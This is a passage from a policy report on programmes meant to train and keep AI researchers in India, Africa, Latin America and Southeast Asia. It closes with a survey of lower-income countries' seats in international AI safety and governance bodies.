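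Ministers tell parliament about models, projects and GPU-hours, but not how many researchers took a job in India because they could get chips there. Sarvam's history suggests that computing helps people who have already decided to stay. Raghavan earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and his co-founder, Pratyush Kumar, at ETH Zurich. They started the company in 2023, before the mission existed, so the mission's chips cannot have brought them home. The chips let them move from fine-tuning a French model to training their own, and gave their younger staff a chance to learn skills they would otherwise have had to go abroad to learn.

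Few researchers outside such companies have the same chance. Foundation-model builders received 83% of the ₹1,275 crore in ThePrint's count, through 16 approvals. Government departments and state-owned companies received 12.5%, while researchers, students and fellows received 0.8%, or about ₹10 crore ($1.2 million) in total. Some researchers were awarded ₹18, enough to subsidise an H100 for about 20 minutes.

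The split looks very different by number of projects. Academics, early-stage researchers and students had 36 (19%) of the 190 projects approved by March. Some imbalance is reasonable, because a model builder needs far more computing than a student. But the whole academic share would pay for only about 720,000 H100-hours at the full bid price, not much more than Sarvam-105B's pre-training run used.

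Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan accept that foundation models deserve support, but object that the mission concentrates its money on a few companies while researchers and small firms struggle for access. They blame selection by committee and want a policy that allows many more experiments, including ones that fail. Their argument is about building an industry, but it applies at least as well to training people. A doctoral student who must wait three months for a committee's decision before testing an idea may well choose a university abroad with its own chips.

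The 8.64 million GPU-hours in the earlier example could instead give each of the mission's 500 planned PhD fellows an eight-GPU server for 90 days, for the same ₹79.5 crore. The fellows could train small language models, though not large ones, test new methods, and write papers good enough for the leading conferences, which is how most researchers start. If the aim is to keep people in research, this would probably help more than another large model, because it would reach 500 students rather than a few dozen engineers.

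India may not have to choose, because many of the chips seem to be idle, and under the new five-year contracts the government will have paid for the time whether or not anyone uses it. It could give unused hours to doctoral students and young lecturers at almost no extra cost, and approve small requests automatically. Lack of computing would then no longer be a reason for students to leave, though they would still need supervisors, and foreign salaries would still tempt the best of them.

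The government could also find out whether large awards keep people at home. It chose 12 teams from more than 500 proposals, so some rejected teams must have been nearly as good as the winners. Comparing where members of those teams and the winning teams work after three and five years would show much more than counting models.

### Whether to own chips or rent them

Renting lets the government start quickly and leaves providers to replace old equipment. Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, objects to public spending on computing because computing gets cheaper every year without government help, and chips are outdated within a few years and nearly worthless after about eight. He would rather the government pay for data in India's many languages, which he argues no foreign company will collect for India.

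His point about depreciation matters much more now that the ministry plans to commit itself for five years. Under the original scheme, the providers owned the chips and took the risk. If prices fall as he expects, the government will still be paying 2026 prices in 2031 for chips that few people want.

He is probably right that data deserves more money. But a model trained two years late is of little use to an engineer who wants to learn now, and Indian teams lacked chips when they could only fine-tune foreign models. The two kinds of spending also support each other. Times of Oman's *India to Augment AI Compute Capacity, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw* (2026) reports that industry leaders proposed "data trusts" at universities in July, which would hold datasets securely for researchers and companies, and that Vaishnaw suggested a pilot at the Indian Institute of Technology Hyderabad. Such a trust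 would be more useful if it also had a few hundred GPUs.

The government is also buying its own system, capable of about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, for a state data centre in Delhi. If that figure uses the same precision as the H100 example, the system matches about 1,100 H100s and could repeat the pre-training of Sarvam-105B in around three weeks. Public ownership would let officials reserve time for research without negotiating with a provider. Engineers could also learn to run a large cluster, which otherwise only data-centre companies' staff would know how to do.

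Indian states can also share chips. Gujarat has opened a scheme for government departments, institutions and selected start-ups, according to IANS's *Gujarat rolls out state-wide GPU framework to support AI projects* (2026). A small local scheme may answer requests faster than a national committee, but it cannot support a large training run.

#### US export rules

India depends on American decisions whether it owns or rents the chips. Nvidia, AMD and Google design nearly all the chips in the programme, and the United States can restrict their export even when they are made in Taiwan.

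In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have divided the world into three groups. Countries in the middle group, including India, could each have imported about 50,000 advanced GPUs by the end of 2027, with exceptions for small orders and for companies that passed an American security review. The mission's 38,231 GPUs would have fitted under that limit, but Yotta's planned order of 95,000 newer and faster ones would have needed an exception.

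The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. India remained under the 2023 controls, which require a licence to send advanced chips to China and several dozen other countries but not to an Indian-owned company. The size of Yotta's order suggests that Indian buyers do not expect to be cut off soon. Export rules are therefore not currently holding back Indian training runs, though a future administration could quickly bring back a limit.

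If that happened, chips already in India would keep working, whereas an American cloud company might have to close an Indian customer's account within days. This is a good reason to have some computing inside the country, but a weaker reason for the government to own it, since chips at Yotta or Tata would be just as safe from a new export limit. In the long term, India could instead design its own chips, and the government supports work on processors based on RISC-V, an open design standard that anyone may use. Students can learn a great deal from that work, but it is unlikely to produce a substitute for the H100 within the five years of the ministry's new contracts.

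## Talent and computing programmes in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia

The lower-income countries of Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia probably have fewer AI researchers than India, and they have less public computing. Small programmes have still trained good researchers in all three regions, and one African network reports that most of its working graduates have stayed on the continent. National AI plans and data-centre deals have much larger budgets, but there is little evidence yet that they have created research jobs.

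### Why the number of researchers matters

Rich countries publish more science than poor ones mainly because they have more researchers. *Infrastructure First* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two groups using World Bank data. The median advanced economy in its sample had 5,709 researchers per million people, and the median country in the Global South had 420. Both groups published a similar number of journal articles per researcher.

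A country of 10 million people with 420 researchers per million would have 4,200 researchers in all fields combined. If one in a hundred worked on AI, the country would have 42 AI researchers, and it would lose almost a quarter of them if ten left.

The figures cover all sciences, and Liu and colleagues warn that foreign co-authors and incomplete staff counts can distort the ratio. Article counts are also a poor measure of influence. India, for example, publishes many AI papers but few highly cited ones. Adding researchers would probably close the gap in the number of papers long before it closed the gap in highly cited ones.

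Liu and colleagues want poor countries to automate laboratory work. At one Chinese institute, a robot station ran 40 to 45 water tests a day, compared with 12 to 15 for a trained person. AI researchers need chips more than robots, and coding agents already multiply their output in a similar way. But someone still has to decide which experiments are worth running, and most countries train very few people to do that.

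Many of those people leave. Prama and colleagues found that more than half of elite graduates who move abroad go to three English-speaking countries: the United States (38.4%), the United Kingdom (7.9%) and Canada (6.8%). Another 5.2% go to the United Arab Emirates. These shares cover all subjects, not only AI.

### Africa

*Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (Agbeyangi and Lukose, June 2026) compiles published figures on the continent's internet connectivity, computing and skills. About 36% of Africans used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% of people worldwide. One gigabyte of mobile data costs around 5% of average monthly income, so the data for a course with 20 gigabytes of video would cost about a month's income.

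Africa has less than 1% of the world's data centres. One industry list includes 256 on the continent, fewer than half the number in the United Kingdom. These counts are a crude measure of computing capacity, because one building full of AI chips can do more computing than dozens of ordinary data centres.

Africa produces less than 5% of the world's AI research, most of it in North Africa, South Africa, Ghana, Nigeria and Kenya. African researchers are more likely to write papers with Europeans or Asians than with colleagues in neighbouring countries, because their funding comes from Europe and Asia. The funders therefore have much influence over what African researchers study.

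Start-ups employ some of Africa's engineers. A 2025 survey found about 63 AI start-ups in South Africa, 59 in Kenya, 57 in Nigeria and 16 in Egypt. African AI start-ups have raised about $1.25 billion since 2019, or roughly $6 million each if it all went to those 195 companies. The start-ups mostly add existing models to products for farming, health or finance. Their staff gain much the same experience as engineers at India's global capability centres, and few learn to train large models.

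Agbeyangi and Lukose consider emigration a serious loss. They attribute it to poor research facilities, unstable funding and low pay, and they note that few AI professors remain to teach the next generation. They do not count the AI researchers who have left, so their study cannot show whether the problem is getting better or worse.

#### A master's degree with a good record

The African Institute for Mathematical Sciences (AIMS) is one of the programmes with the best evidence on where their graduates go. It opened in Cape Town in 2003 and now also teaches in Senegal, Ghana, Cameroon and Rwanda. Students on its main one-year master's take short, intensive courses in computing and mathematics and then do a research project.

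Nakiyingi reports in *African Institute for Mathematical Sciences (AIMS)* that 3,177 people had completed an AIMS master's by August 2023, and that 78% of the alumni who had jobs worked in Africa. University teaching and research were among their most common occupations. These jobs are particularly valuable because a lecturer can supervise other people's projects for decades.

The 78% figure leaves out the 35% of alumni who were still studying, most of them for doctorates. Some of those students were probably abroad. At the end of 2022, 88% of alumni were in work or further study, so about 53% had jobs. The 78% of them who worked in Africa were about 41% of all alumni. Even if every student was in Africa, the share of alumni working or studying there would be 76%. AIMS employs Nakiyingi. Graduates who lose touch with the institute may also be more likely to live abroad.

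AIMS also runs a more specialised degree, the African Master's in Machine Intelligence (AMMI). It started in 2018 with money from Google and Facebook, and close to 200 people had graduated by August 2021, according to AIMS's *The Timely Launch of the African Master's in Machine Intelligence* (2021). The AMMI website gives an acceptance rate of 6% and a graduation rate of 91%.

Nakiyingi reports that 81% of graduates of the African Master's in Machine Intelligence went into employment, compared with 59% for the standard master's at the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences (AIMS). They may have found good jobs more easily, or fewer of them may have gone on to a doctorate. Some graduates could do research without leaving the continent, because Google opened an AI laboratory in Accra in 2019, led by the degree's founder, Moustapha Cissé.

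A third degree, AI for Science, began in 2023 in partnership with Google DeepMind. It took 39 students in 2025, according to an AIMS South Africa newsletter (2025). Both AI degrees depend on American technology companies and could close if those companies change their priorities.

AIMS also produces only around 300 master's graduates a year for a continent of about 1.5 billion people. Rwanda, with about 14 million people, would have about 5,900 researchers at Liu and colleagues' median density. AIMS would need almost 20 years to double that number, even if all its graduates went to Rwanda and became researchers.

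#### Research networks run by volunteers

The Deep Learning Indaba is a week of AI teaching and research talks, held in a different African city each year. In 2025 it received 2,974 applications and brought 988 people to Kigali, 390 of them on travel grants, according to its *Impact Report 2025* (2026). They included 98 doctoral students and 138 master's students.

A week is too short to learn how to do research, but the Indaba also arranges mentoring throughout the year. In 2025, 20 of its 135 mentoring pairs were for authors preparing papers. The Indaba also trained reviewers for its first archived proceedings, which included 19 of the 95 papers submitted. Reviewers learn to spot a missing comparison or a result that could be due to a lucky choice of test set.

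Volunteers run smaller events called IndabaX in their own countries. The 44 events held in 2025 had about 6,000 attendees in total and received an average grant of $2,000. The Indaba therefore spent about $15 per attendee, although local sponsors probably added more. India's small-city laboratories cost about $160 per trainee, but they teach for several weeks.

The Indaba's organisers say they have not systematically measured participants' later careers. Participants rated the event 4.5 out of 5 for shaping their ideas about future study and work, but this rating reflects their plans, not what they went on to do. New surveys will follow participants for 12 months, which is long enough to find out who started a doctorate but not who finished one or where they worked afterwards.

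Two prizewinners now work or study at African universities. Geraud Nangue Tasse, who lectures at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, won a runner-up prize for a doctoral thesis on reinforcement learning, which included ways for an agent to combine old skills to solve new tasks. Cynthia Amol built a dataset of political misinformation in mixed Swahili and English for her master's and is now doing a doctorate at Maseno University in Kenya. Only students at African universities can win these prizes, so the winners are not typical of everyone who attends.

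Several specialist communities grew out of Indaba workshops. The best known is Masakhane, whose members build language technology for African languages. They collect text and speech, train models and publish together, often without a large grant. Agbeyangi and Lukose credit Masakhane with producing more than 400 models and more than 20 datasets, and with training over 100 data scientists. Masakhane is now collecting 500 hours of speech in each of 50 languages, with support from the Gates Foundation, Google.org and Microsoft.

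In *The Rise of AfricaNLP*, Belay, Hussen and colleagues (2025) measured the growth of African NLP research. They searched for papers by country, language and community name, used two language models to sort 36,494 results, and checked the likely matches by hand. The number of papers rose steadily from 2005 and much faster after 2019, when Masakhane and similar groups were becoming active.

The communities deserve only part of the credit, because models trained on many languages appeared at about the same time. Researchers could adapt these models with little data, which made it much easier to publish on languages such as Hausa or Luganda.

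Many people in this field work outside Africa. The survey by Belay and colleagues has 14 authors, split evenly between African and foreign institutions, and its lead author is at a university in Mexico City. Masakhane's great advantage is that people who move to London or Hamburg can keep working with colleagues in Kano or Pretoria. But a researcher in London usually can't supervise a thesis in Kano, so the university there still needs its own staff.

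Masakhane's work teaches some skills that frontier developers need. According to one paper in the Indaba's 2025 proceedings, current language models support only 42 of Africa's more than 2,000 languages. Masakhane's members know how to collect data in the others and how to judge the quality of a model's answers. They get much less practice with very large training runs, which require chips that few of them have.

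#### Nigeria's three million trainees

Nigeria's Three Million Technical Talent programme began in late 2023 and aims to teach software, data, AI and other technical skills to three million people by 2027. The government planned to train 30,000 people in the first phase and 270,000 in the second, together a tenth of the target.

The courses last months and are mostly for beginners, so the total, like Telangana's target, will not measure how many people can train a model. Finding employers will also be difficult. Three million trainees would be more than 50,000 for each of Nigeria's 57 AI start-ups, although banks, telecoms companies and foreign firms that hire remotely will also want some of them.

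Remote work might keep people in Nigeria who would otherwise leave. It would bring foreign salaries into the country and let engineers work with more experienced colleagues. A useful measure would be how many trainees earn a living from technical work two years after the course, and how many of those still live in Nigeria. Even good results would be weak evidence that the course helps produce researchers, who need several more years of study.

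#### Computing for African researchers

Few members of Zindi, an African data-science competition platform, have powerful chips of their own. According to the South African technology magazine Brainstorm, 95% use laptops without GPUs or rely on Google Colab, an online service with a limited free version.

The University of Cape Town is planning a shared computing cluster, the African Compute Initiative. In March 2026, it expected the cluster to open within 12 months, with about 100 active users in the first year and 300 at five or more institutions by the end of the third, according to the university's *UCT to lead Africa's first higher education dedicated AI compute initiative* (2026). The project is part of a £58 million programme that Britain and Canada are funding, though most of that money is for other purposes.

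The cluster was still at the design stage in the middle of the year. *African Compute Initiative's inception workshop advances shared vision for AI infrastructure* (Thwani, 2026) describes a meeting in May at which researchers and funders discussed what to build. Rob Simmonds, who runs another research system at the university, warned that a cluster loses most value in its first 18 months. He argued that getting a reliable system quickly was more important than getting the fastest one possible.

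Computing programmes also have to decide who gets computing time. Giving every university an equal share would leave a small department with much more time per person than Cape Town's, while making every user wait equally long would favour the universities with the most researchers. Either rule would still favour academics more than India's programme does.

The plan suits African conditions well because researchers with unreliable internet will be able to prepare a job offline, send it when they have a connection and collect the results later. The university already runs a research cloud that has supported more than 1,000 scientists since 2015. If the cluster opens on time, it could help students finish AI doctorates in Africa without using a foreign university's chips.

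#### What Cassava has built and what it has announced

Africa already has one large commercial AI cluster, in Cape Town. It belongs to Cassava Technologies, founded by the Zimbabwean billionaire Strive Masiyiwa. The cluster ranked 36th in the June 2026 TOP500 list of the world's fastest computers.

The ranking also provides a check on the number of chips. It lists 285,696 cores, including the processing units inside each GPU. Counted this way, a server with eight Nvidia H200 GPUs and two 48-core processors has 1,152 cores. The system therefore has 248 servers and 1,984 GPUs, which matches the company's figure of about 2,000.

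| Project | Size | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Cassava, Cape Town | About 2,000 GPUs | Working |
| Cassava, Johannesburg | 20 megawatts | Planned |
| Cassava, five African countries | 12,000 GPUs | Announced in 2025, mostly not in use |
| Cassava, whole continent by 2030 | 40,000 GPUs | Ambition |
| AI centre near Casablanca | 500 megawatts | Announced |

*Cassava maps path to 40,000 GPUs* (Bannier, 2026) reports the Johannesburg plan and the two larger targets. In *Infrastructure fundamental for Africa to realise AI ambitions* (Tredger, 2026), a Cassava executive says that 40,000 GPUs would need more than 100 megawatts. At that rate, the Johannesburg site could power at most 8,000. *NVIDIA Confirms Morocco in Two African AI Compute Projects* (Whitehead, 2026) describes the Casablanca project.

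Cassava has given conflicting accounts of the 12,000 chips. In November 2025, Masiyiwa said the company had bought them (Brainstorm). Six months later, the head of its South African business called 12,000 to 13,000 GPUs an "aspiration" (ITWeb). The later statement is easier to believe, because Cassava is now reportedly trying to raise up to $1 billion, mostly for GPUs (Popa, 2026, *Cassava reportedly seeks up to $1bn for Nvidia chips for African AI*, citing Bloomberg).

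The $1 billion would not be enough for 40,000 GPUs. The original plan for 12,000 GPUs could cost as much as $720 million, according to TechCentral. If that sum was for all 12,000, each would cost $60,000 including its share of the building and equipment, and $1 billion would pay for fewer than 17,000.

Cassava is also expanding through partners. In September, it and Vodafone Egypt began renting GPUs to Egyptian companies and government bodies, according to Whitehead's *Vodafone Egypt and Cassava Launch Egypt's First AI Factory* (2026).

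The Cape Town cluster's 1,984 GPUs could repeat the pre-training of India's Sarvam-105B in about 11 days. In 90 days, at the usual 40% efficiency, they could perform about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, half as many as 4,000 H100s. But no African team has yet used the cluster to train a model of that size. Customers have already filled it, although the company is looking for investors and so has an incentive to report full data centres. In India, by contrast, officials complain of too little demand.

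Most of these customers are probably businesses that want to run or adapt existing models. Researchers need affordable prices or someone else to cover the cost. The Rockefeller Foundation (2025) has arranged access for some of the organisations it funds in eight African countries, which will help non-profits more than doctoral students.

### Latin America

Latin Americans use AI a great deal but develop little of it. The region accounts for 14% of visits to AI websites, more than its share of the world's internet users, according to the *Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index ILIA 2025* (2025). The United Nations economic commission for the region (ECLAC) produces the index with Chile's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA).

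Local researchers can find problems that foreign developers miss. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) compared search engines with AI assistants on recent events in nine countries. The assistants used less local news and a narrower range of sources than the search engines. A study like this needs knowledge of the region's newspapers more than expensive chips, so it is a good way for a small research group to contribute. But the group depends on the companies that run the assistants to act on its findings and fix the problem.

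#### Brazil's plan and its supercomputer

Brazil has Latin America's largest public programme. In July 2024 the government announced an AI plan worth about R$23 billion (roughly $4 billion) up to 2028, more than three times the budget of the IndiaAI Mission.

| Part of the plan | Budget | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI in business | R$13.8 billion | 60% |
| Computing and research infrastructure | R$5.8 billion | 25% |
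| Public services | R$1.8 billion | 8% |
| Training and public education | R$1.2 billion | 5% |
| Early projects and regulation | R$0.5 billion | 2% |

Brazil's plan is less generous to researchers than it looks from the total. Much of the money for business is credit that companies must repay, and training gets a smaller share than in India. However, Brazil's public universities already charge doctoral students no tuition, and separate budgets pay their grants.

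Brazil's main public computer for science is Santos Dumont, at a national laboratory in Petrópolis, near Rio de Janeiro. A recent upgrade raised its peak speed from about 5 to about 20 petaflops (a petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations a second). Cassava's cluster has a peak of 102 petaflops on the same kind of measure. Santos Dumont also serves physicists, chemists and climate scientists, so AI researchers get only part of its capacity. They can train small models and test new methods there, which is enough for most doctoral projects.

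The AI plan also aims to give Brazil one of the world's five fastest supercomputers. A high ranking would attract attention, but the wait for time on the machine would matter more to students. Brazil might train more people for the same money by building several smaller clusters at universities.

Pay is probably a bigger reason to leave. A federal doctoral grant has been R$3,100 a month (about $550) since 2023, which is hard to live on in São Paulo. In 2024 the government set aside about R$1 billion to attract up to 1,000 Brazilian researchers in all fields from abroad. That is about $180,000 each, which is more than India's Ramanujan Fellowship pays over five years and would be realistic for a researcher who needs only modest computing.

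Companies have also kept some good engineers in Brazil. In 2005 Google bought Akwan, a search company founded by professors at the Federal University of Minas Gerais, and built an engineering centre in Belo Horizonte around it. Brazil lost control of Akwan's technology, but the centre gave many of the people who understood the technology a reason to stay. Graduates of the university could also work for a leading technology company without leaving the city.

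#### Latam-GPT

Latam-GPT is a language model for Latin America. CENIA coordinates the project from Chile, with help from universities, libraries and public bodies in several other countries. They released the first version in February 2026 after spending about $550,000, much of it from the development bank CAF.

That budget could not pay for a leading model. At $2 an hour, it would rent 275,000 GPU-hours, roughly half the computing that Sarvam-105B used in pre-training. The team therefore used Amazon's cloud to train an open model from Meta further on Latin American text. Its members learned to collect data from many countries, settle copyright questions and run a long training job, but they did not have to design a model or choose the settings for training one from scratch.

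Building on an existing model was a sensible choice for a first project, because an original model on the same budget would have been small and much less useful. The partners now have data and contacts for a second version. CENIA plans to train later versions on a new computer, costing about $5 million, at the University of Tarapacá in northern Chile.

The project's leadership shows how unequal the region is. Chile is a high-income country with a national AI centre that can pay full-time staff. A university in Honduras or Bolivia can contribute text, but its students will learn much less about training models unless some of them spend time with the central team. Exchanges of a few months would be a cheap way to spread those skills.

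#### Who leaves Latin America

Graduate emigration was low in Brazil and high in Central America, but these figures are only a rough guide to the emigration of AI talent because they cover all subjects and are more than 20 years old.

Regional organisations are aware of the problem. ECLAC (CEPAL in Spanish) held a discussion on AI talent flight when it launched the regional index, according to its *Índice Latinoamericano de Inteligencia Artificial* (2025). The speakers came from LinkedIn, a Chilean employers' federation, Chile's training agency, an AI skills project and the Organization of American States. They could speak with authority about the wider workforce, but none came from a university or an AI laboratory, where most people with a chance of joining a frontier developer work.

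Researchers could measure this emigration fairly easily by tracing conference authors from Brazil, Mexico and Argentina, as the Carnegie Endowment did for China. The sample would be small, but several years of papers would show whether the region keeps half of its leading authors or a fifth, as India did in 2022.

### Southeast Asia

Malaysia, Indonesia and Viet Nam have attracted billions of dollars from foreign technology companies. Okolo and Raji cite a 2021 ranking that listed Kuala Lumpur, Jakarta and Bangkok as emerging AI hubs. The ranking predates most of the region's large data-centre deals, so it does not show whether those deals have attracted researchers.

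| | Viet Nam | Malaysia | Indonesia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training target | 50,000 chip engineers by 2030 | 60,000 chip engineers | 840,000 people with AI skills by 2025, through Microsoft |
| Foreign investment | Samsung research centre, $220 million | Microsoft, $2.2 billion; Google, $2 billion | Microsoft, $1.7 billion |
| Local AI work | VinAI, a research laboratory | Ilmu, a Malay-language model | Sahabat-AI, a family of Indonesian models |

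The training targets cover very different skills. Viet Nam's is for chip engineers, who need a degree and can often move into AI hardware or the software that runs it. Most of Microsoft's Indonesian trainees took short courses on using AI, which would put them in tier 0 (AI-literate staff). Viet Nam's target therefore matters more for frontier AI than Indonesia's, although it is about 17 times smaller.

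#### Whether data centres create research jobs

A data centre needs many builders for a year or two, and then a much smaller staff of electricians, cooling engineers, network specialists and guards. Researchers can use its chips from anywhere. The University of Cape Town plans to serve 300 researchers with a cluster that requires only four new technical staff. Almost all the research jobs around a cluster therefore depend on universities and companies having money to hire its users.

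Singapore paused approvals for new data centres from 2019 to 2022 because they used too much land and electricity, and many companies built across the border in Johor, Malaysia, instead. But the leading research jobs stayed in Singapore, which has two of the world's top twenty institutions for papers at NeurIPS. A talented student from Johor can do a doctorate in Singapore and may have little reason to return.

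Google forecast that its $2 billion investment would support 26,500 jobs in Malaysia by 2030. The estimate includes jobs in health care, education and finance that depend on Google's services, so very few are likely to be in AI research. Data centres can still bring a country tax revenue and a better power grid.

Governments could bargain for more. A data centre with 40,000 GPUs that set aside 1% of them for local universities would provide 3.5 million GPU-hours a year, almost five times what the whole academic share of India's subsidy would buy. The company would lose little, particularly if researchers used the chips when customers did not need them. Malaysia had a strong bargaining position when companies wanted to leave Singapore, and other countries will have similar chances as demand for electricity grows.

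#### Viet Nam's company laboratories

Of the three, Viet Nam has probably done the most to create research jobs. The conglomerate Vingroup founded VinAI in 2019 and hired Hung Bui, a former Google DeepMind researcher, to lead it. The laboratory offered recent graduates a two-year residency in which they worked on papers for leading conferences. Many then went abroad for doctorates, much as fellows at Microsoft Research in Bengaluru do.

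Foreign companies later bought some of Vingroup's AI teams. Nvidia bought VinBrain, a medical AI company, in December 2024, and Qualcomm bought VinAI's generative AI division the following April. A foreign owner can offer better pay and more computing power, and may keep people in Hanoi who would otherwise have moved to California. But it also decides what they work on and can close the office if its plans change.

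Viet Nam also has commercial computing. The technology company FPT announced a $200 million AI centre with Nvidia in 2024, and its system in Viet Nam ranked among the world's 40 fastest computers in June 2025. A graduate of the VinAI residency therefore has some chance of finding both an employer and enough chips without leaving the country, which is much rarer in Indonesia.

#### Indonesia's researchers abroad

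Indonesia has a research network like Masakhane. In a project called NusaCrowd, volunteers brought together 137 datasets in Indonesian and the country's many regional languages. Several of the leading organisers worked in Hong Kong, Abu Dhabi or the United States. The project made research on Indonesian languages much easier, and a student in Yogyakarta can now use its data, but the best-paid jobs that draw on this experience are mostly still abroad.

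Sahabat-AI gives some engineers similar work at home. The telecoms company Indosat and the technology group GoTo released its first models in 2024, adapting them from open models by Google and Meta. Sahabat-AI's engineers, like the Latam-GPT team, have learned to fit a foreign model to local needs.

#### A tax scheme that brought some Malaysians home

Malaysia has tried to bring skilled emigrants back by lowering their taxes. About a million Malaysians lived abroad in 2010, more than half of them in Singapore, and around a third of the emigrants had a degree. The Returning Expert Programme offers people who come home a flat income tax rate of 15% for five years.

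World Bank economists compared applicants who narrowly met the conditions with others who narrowly missed them. Approval raised the chance of return by about 40% for people who already had a job offer in Malaysia, but had no clear effect on those without one. The scheme roughly paid for itself, because those who returned paid taxes that the government would not otherwise have received.

This is better evidence than most programmes have, since the two groups were very similar except for the tax offer. The evidence covers all professions, and AI researchers may care more about computing and colleagues than about tax. But the result fits Taiwan's experience with its chip engineers. A lower tax rate can persuade people to take good jobs at home, but it can't make up for a lack of those jobs.

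### Which programmes have kept researchers

The same four questions give very different answers in each region:

| | Who trains researchers | Who employs them | Main shared computing | Best evidence on who stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Leading public institutes | Universities, Google, Microsoft, Sarvam AI | 38,231 GPUs in the national programme, not all running | A fifth of leading conference authors worked at home in 2022 |
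| Africa | AIMS and a few universities, with help from volunteer networks | Universities, start-ups, Google | About 2,000 GPUs at Cassava | 78% of employed AIMS alumni work in Africa |
| Latin America | Public universities | Universities, Google in Belo Horizonte | Santos Dumont, about 20 petaflops | Low graduate emigration from Brazil, high from Central America |
| Southeast Asia | Universities, VinAI | Samsung, Qualcomm, universities in Singapore | FPT's commercial system in Viet Nam | Tax scheme brought back Malaysians who had job offers |

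AIMS has the best record of training people who stayed, but its 78% retention rate does not show that Africa keeps its talent better than India. The AIMS figure covers master's graduates in every branch of mathematics, while the Indian one covers a small elite that foreign laboratories compete to hire. The AIMS rate might well be much lower if it counted only graduates who had published at NeurIPS.

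Programmes seem to keep people when jobs are available to them. AIMS graduates can become university lecturers, engineers from Belo Horizonte can work for Google in their own city, and the Malaysian tax scheme worked for people with a job offer.

Volunteer networks such as Masakhane and the Indaba are very good value. They help people start research and keep emigrants in touch with colleagues at home, but they cannot pay salaries, so whether their members stay depends on other funders. A small amount of public money for lectureships in Nigeria, Kenya and Uganda, where many Indaba participants come from, could therefore do a lot to keep researchers there.

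The case for mass training or data centres as a way to keep researchers is much weaker. Nigeria's programme may help many people find better work, and Johor's data centres may bring in useful tax revenue, but neither leads directly to a research job. Shared computing such as Cape Town's planned cluster is more promising because its users will already be researchers. It could remove one of their reasons to leave, though it will not raise their salaries.

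The first graduates of the African Master's in Machine Intelligence finished in 2019, so they have had seven years to complete a doctorate and choose where to live. AIMS could find most of the first 200 graduates in a few weeks and publish how many work in research, in which countries and for which employers. Other African governments would then know whether the degree is worth copying.

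## Who holds seats where AI safety rules are written

Lower-income countries have many seats in the United Nations bodies on AI but far fewer in the groups that write technical tests for advanced models. None of these international bodies can order a laboratory to do anything, so although India hosted the latest global AI summit, its most direct influence on AI companies has come through its own law.

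### The network of safety institutes

Several governments have institutes that test advanced AI models. These institutes work together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, lists the network's ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only lower-income member, and India is not a member.

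The network agrees on testing methods. In July 2026 it completed its first guidance for independent evaluators, which explains how to choose a benchmark and how to keep test settings consistent so that two teams can compare results. It also covers capability elicitation, or getting a model to perform as well as it can. This matters because a weak test can make a dangerous model look harmless.

Rich countries did most of the visible drafting. The guidance builds on an American document, NIST AI 800-2, and the institutes of Singapore, Canada and France each wrote a companion paper. Britain has coordinated the network since its members met in San Diego in December 2025, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The US standards agency, NIST (2026), reported that the consensus in San Diego reflected many of its own centre's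 efforts, and that the centre would keep advocating for American interests. American ideas are therefore easy to trace in the network's guidance, but there is no similar record of ideas from Kenya.

Kenya has gained something from its membership in the network. In 2025 Singapore's institute led a joint exercise that tested models in ten languages, including Kiswahili. The exercise also covered Telugu, the main language of the Indian states of Andhra Pradesh and Telangana, even though India is outside the network. But India has no formal say in what the network tests next.

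### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

Lower-income countries are much better represented on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in 2025. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* lists the countries of all 40 members. About 17 come from lower-income countries, including two from China. Eight members, a fifth of the panel, come from Africa, which produces less than 5% of the world's AI research. No country may have more than two members, which prevents the United States and China from dominating.

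The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay and the United States against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The vote shows that developing countries, with European support, can create an international body over American objections, but they cannot give it power over American companies this way. The panel summarises existing research once a year and has no right to inspect a model.

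The official member list of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) gives nationalities, which can differ from where members work. It lists Hoda Heidari of Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh under Iran, Mennatallah El-Assady of ETH Zurich under Egypt, and Tegawendé Bissyandé of the University of Luxembourg under Burkina Faso. All three may understand their home countries' needs very well, but they work at institutions in rich countries.

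Other members show that research careers at home can lead to a seat. Vukosi Marivate, of the University of Pretoria, helped found the Deep Learning Indaba. Joyce Nakatumba-Nabende works at Makerere University in Kampala, and Balaraman Ravindran heads the data science and AI department at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. The panel's two chairs are the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Mila, the Montreal institute Bengio founded, says several members of its community contributed to the panel's first report.

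#### What governments asked for

The UN also holds a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which every government has an equal seat. The first session, in Geneva in July 2026, drew delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired it, so a lower-income country helped write the official summary.

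More than 1,500 organisations and individuals sent written comments before the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). Many governments want engineers, computing and data before they discuss limits on models they do not build. The South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, asked for financing and measurable progress in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026).

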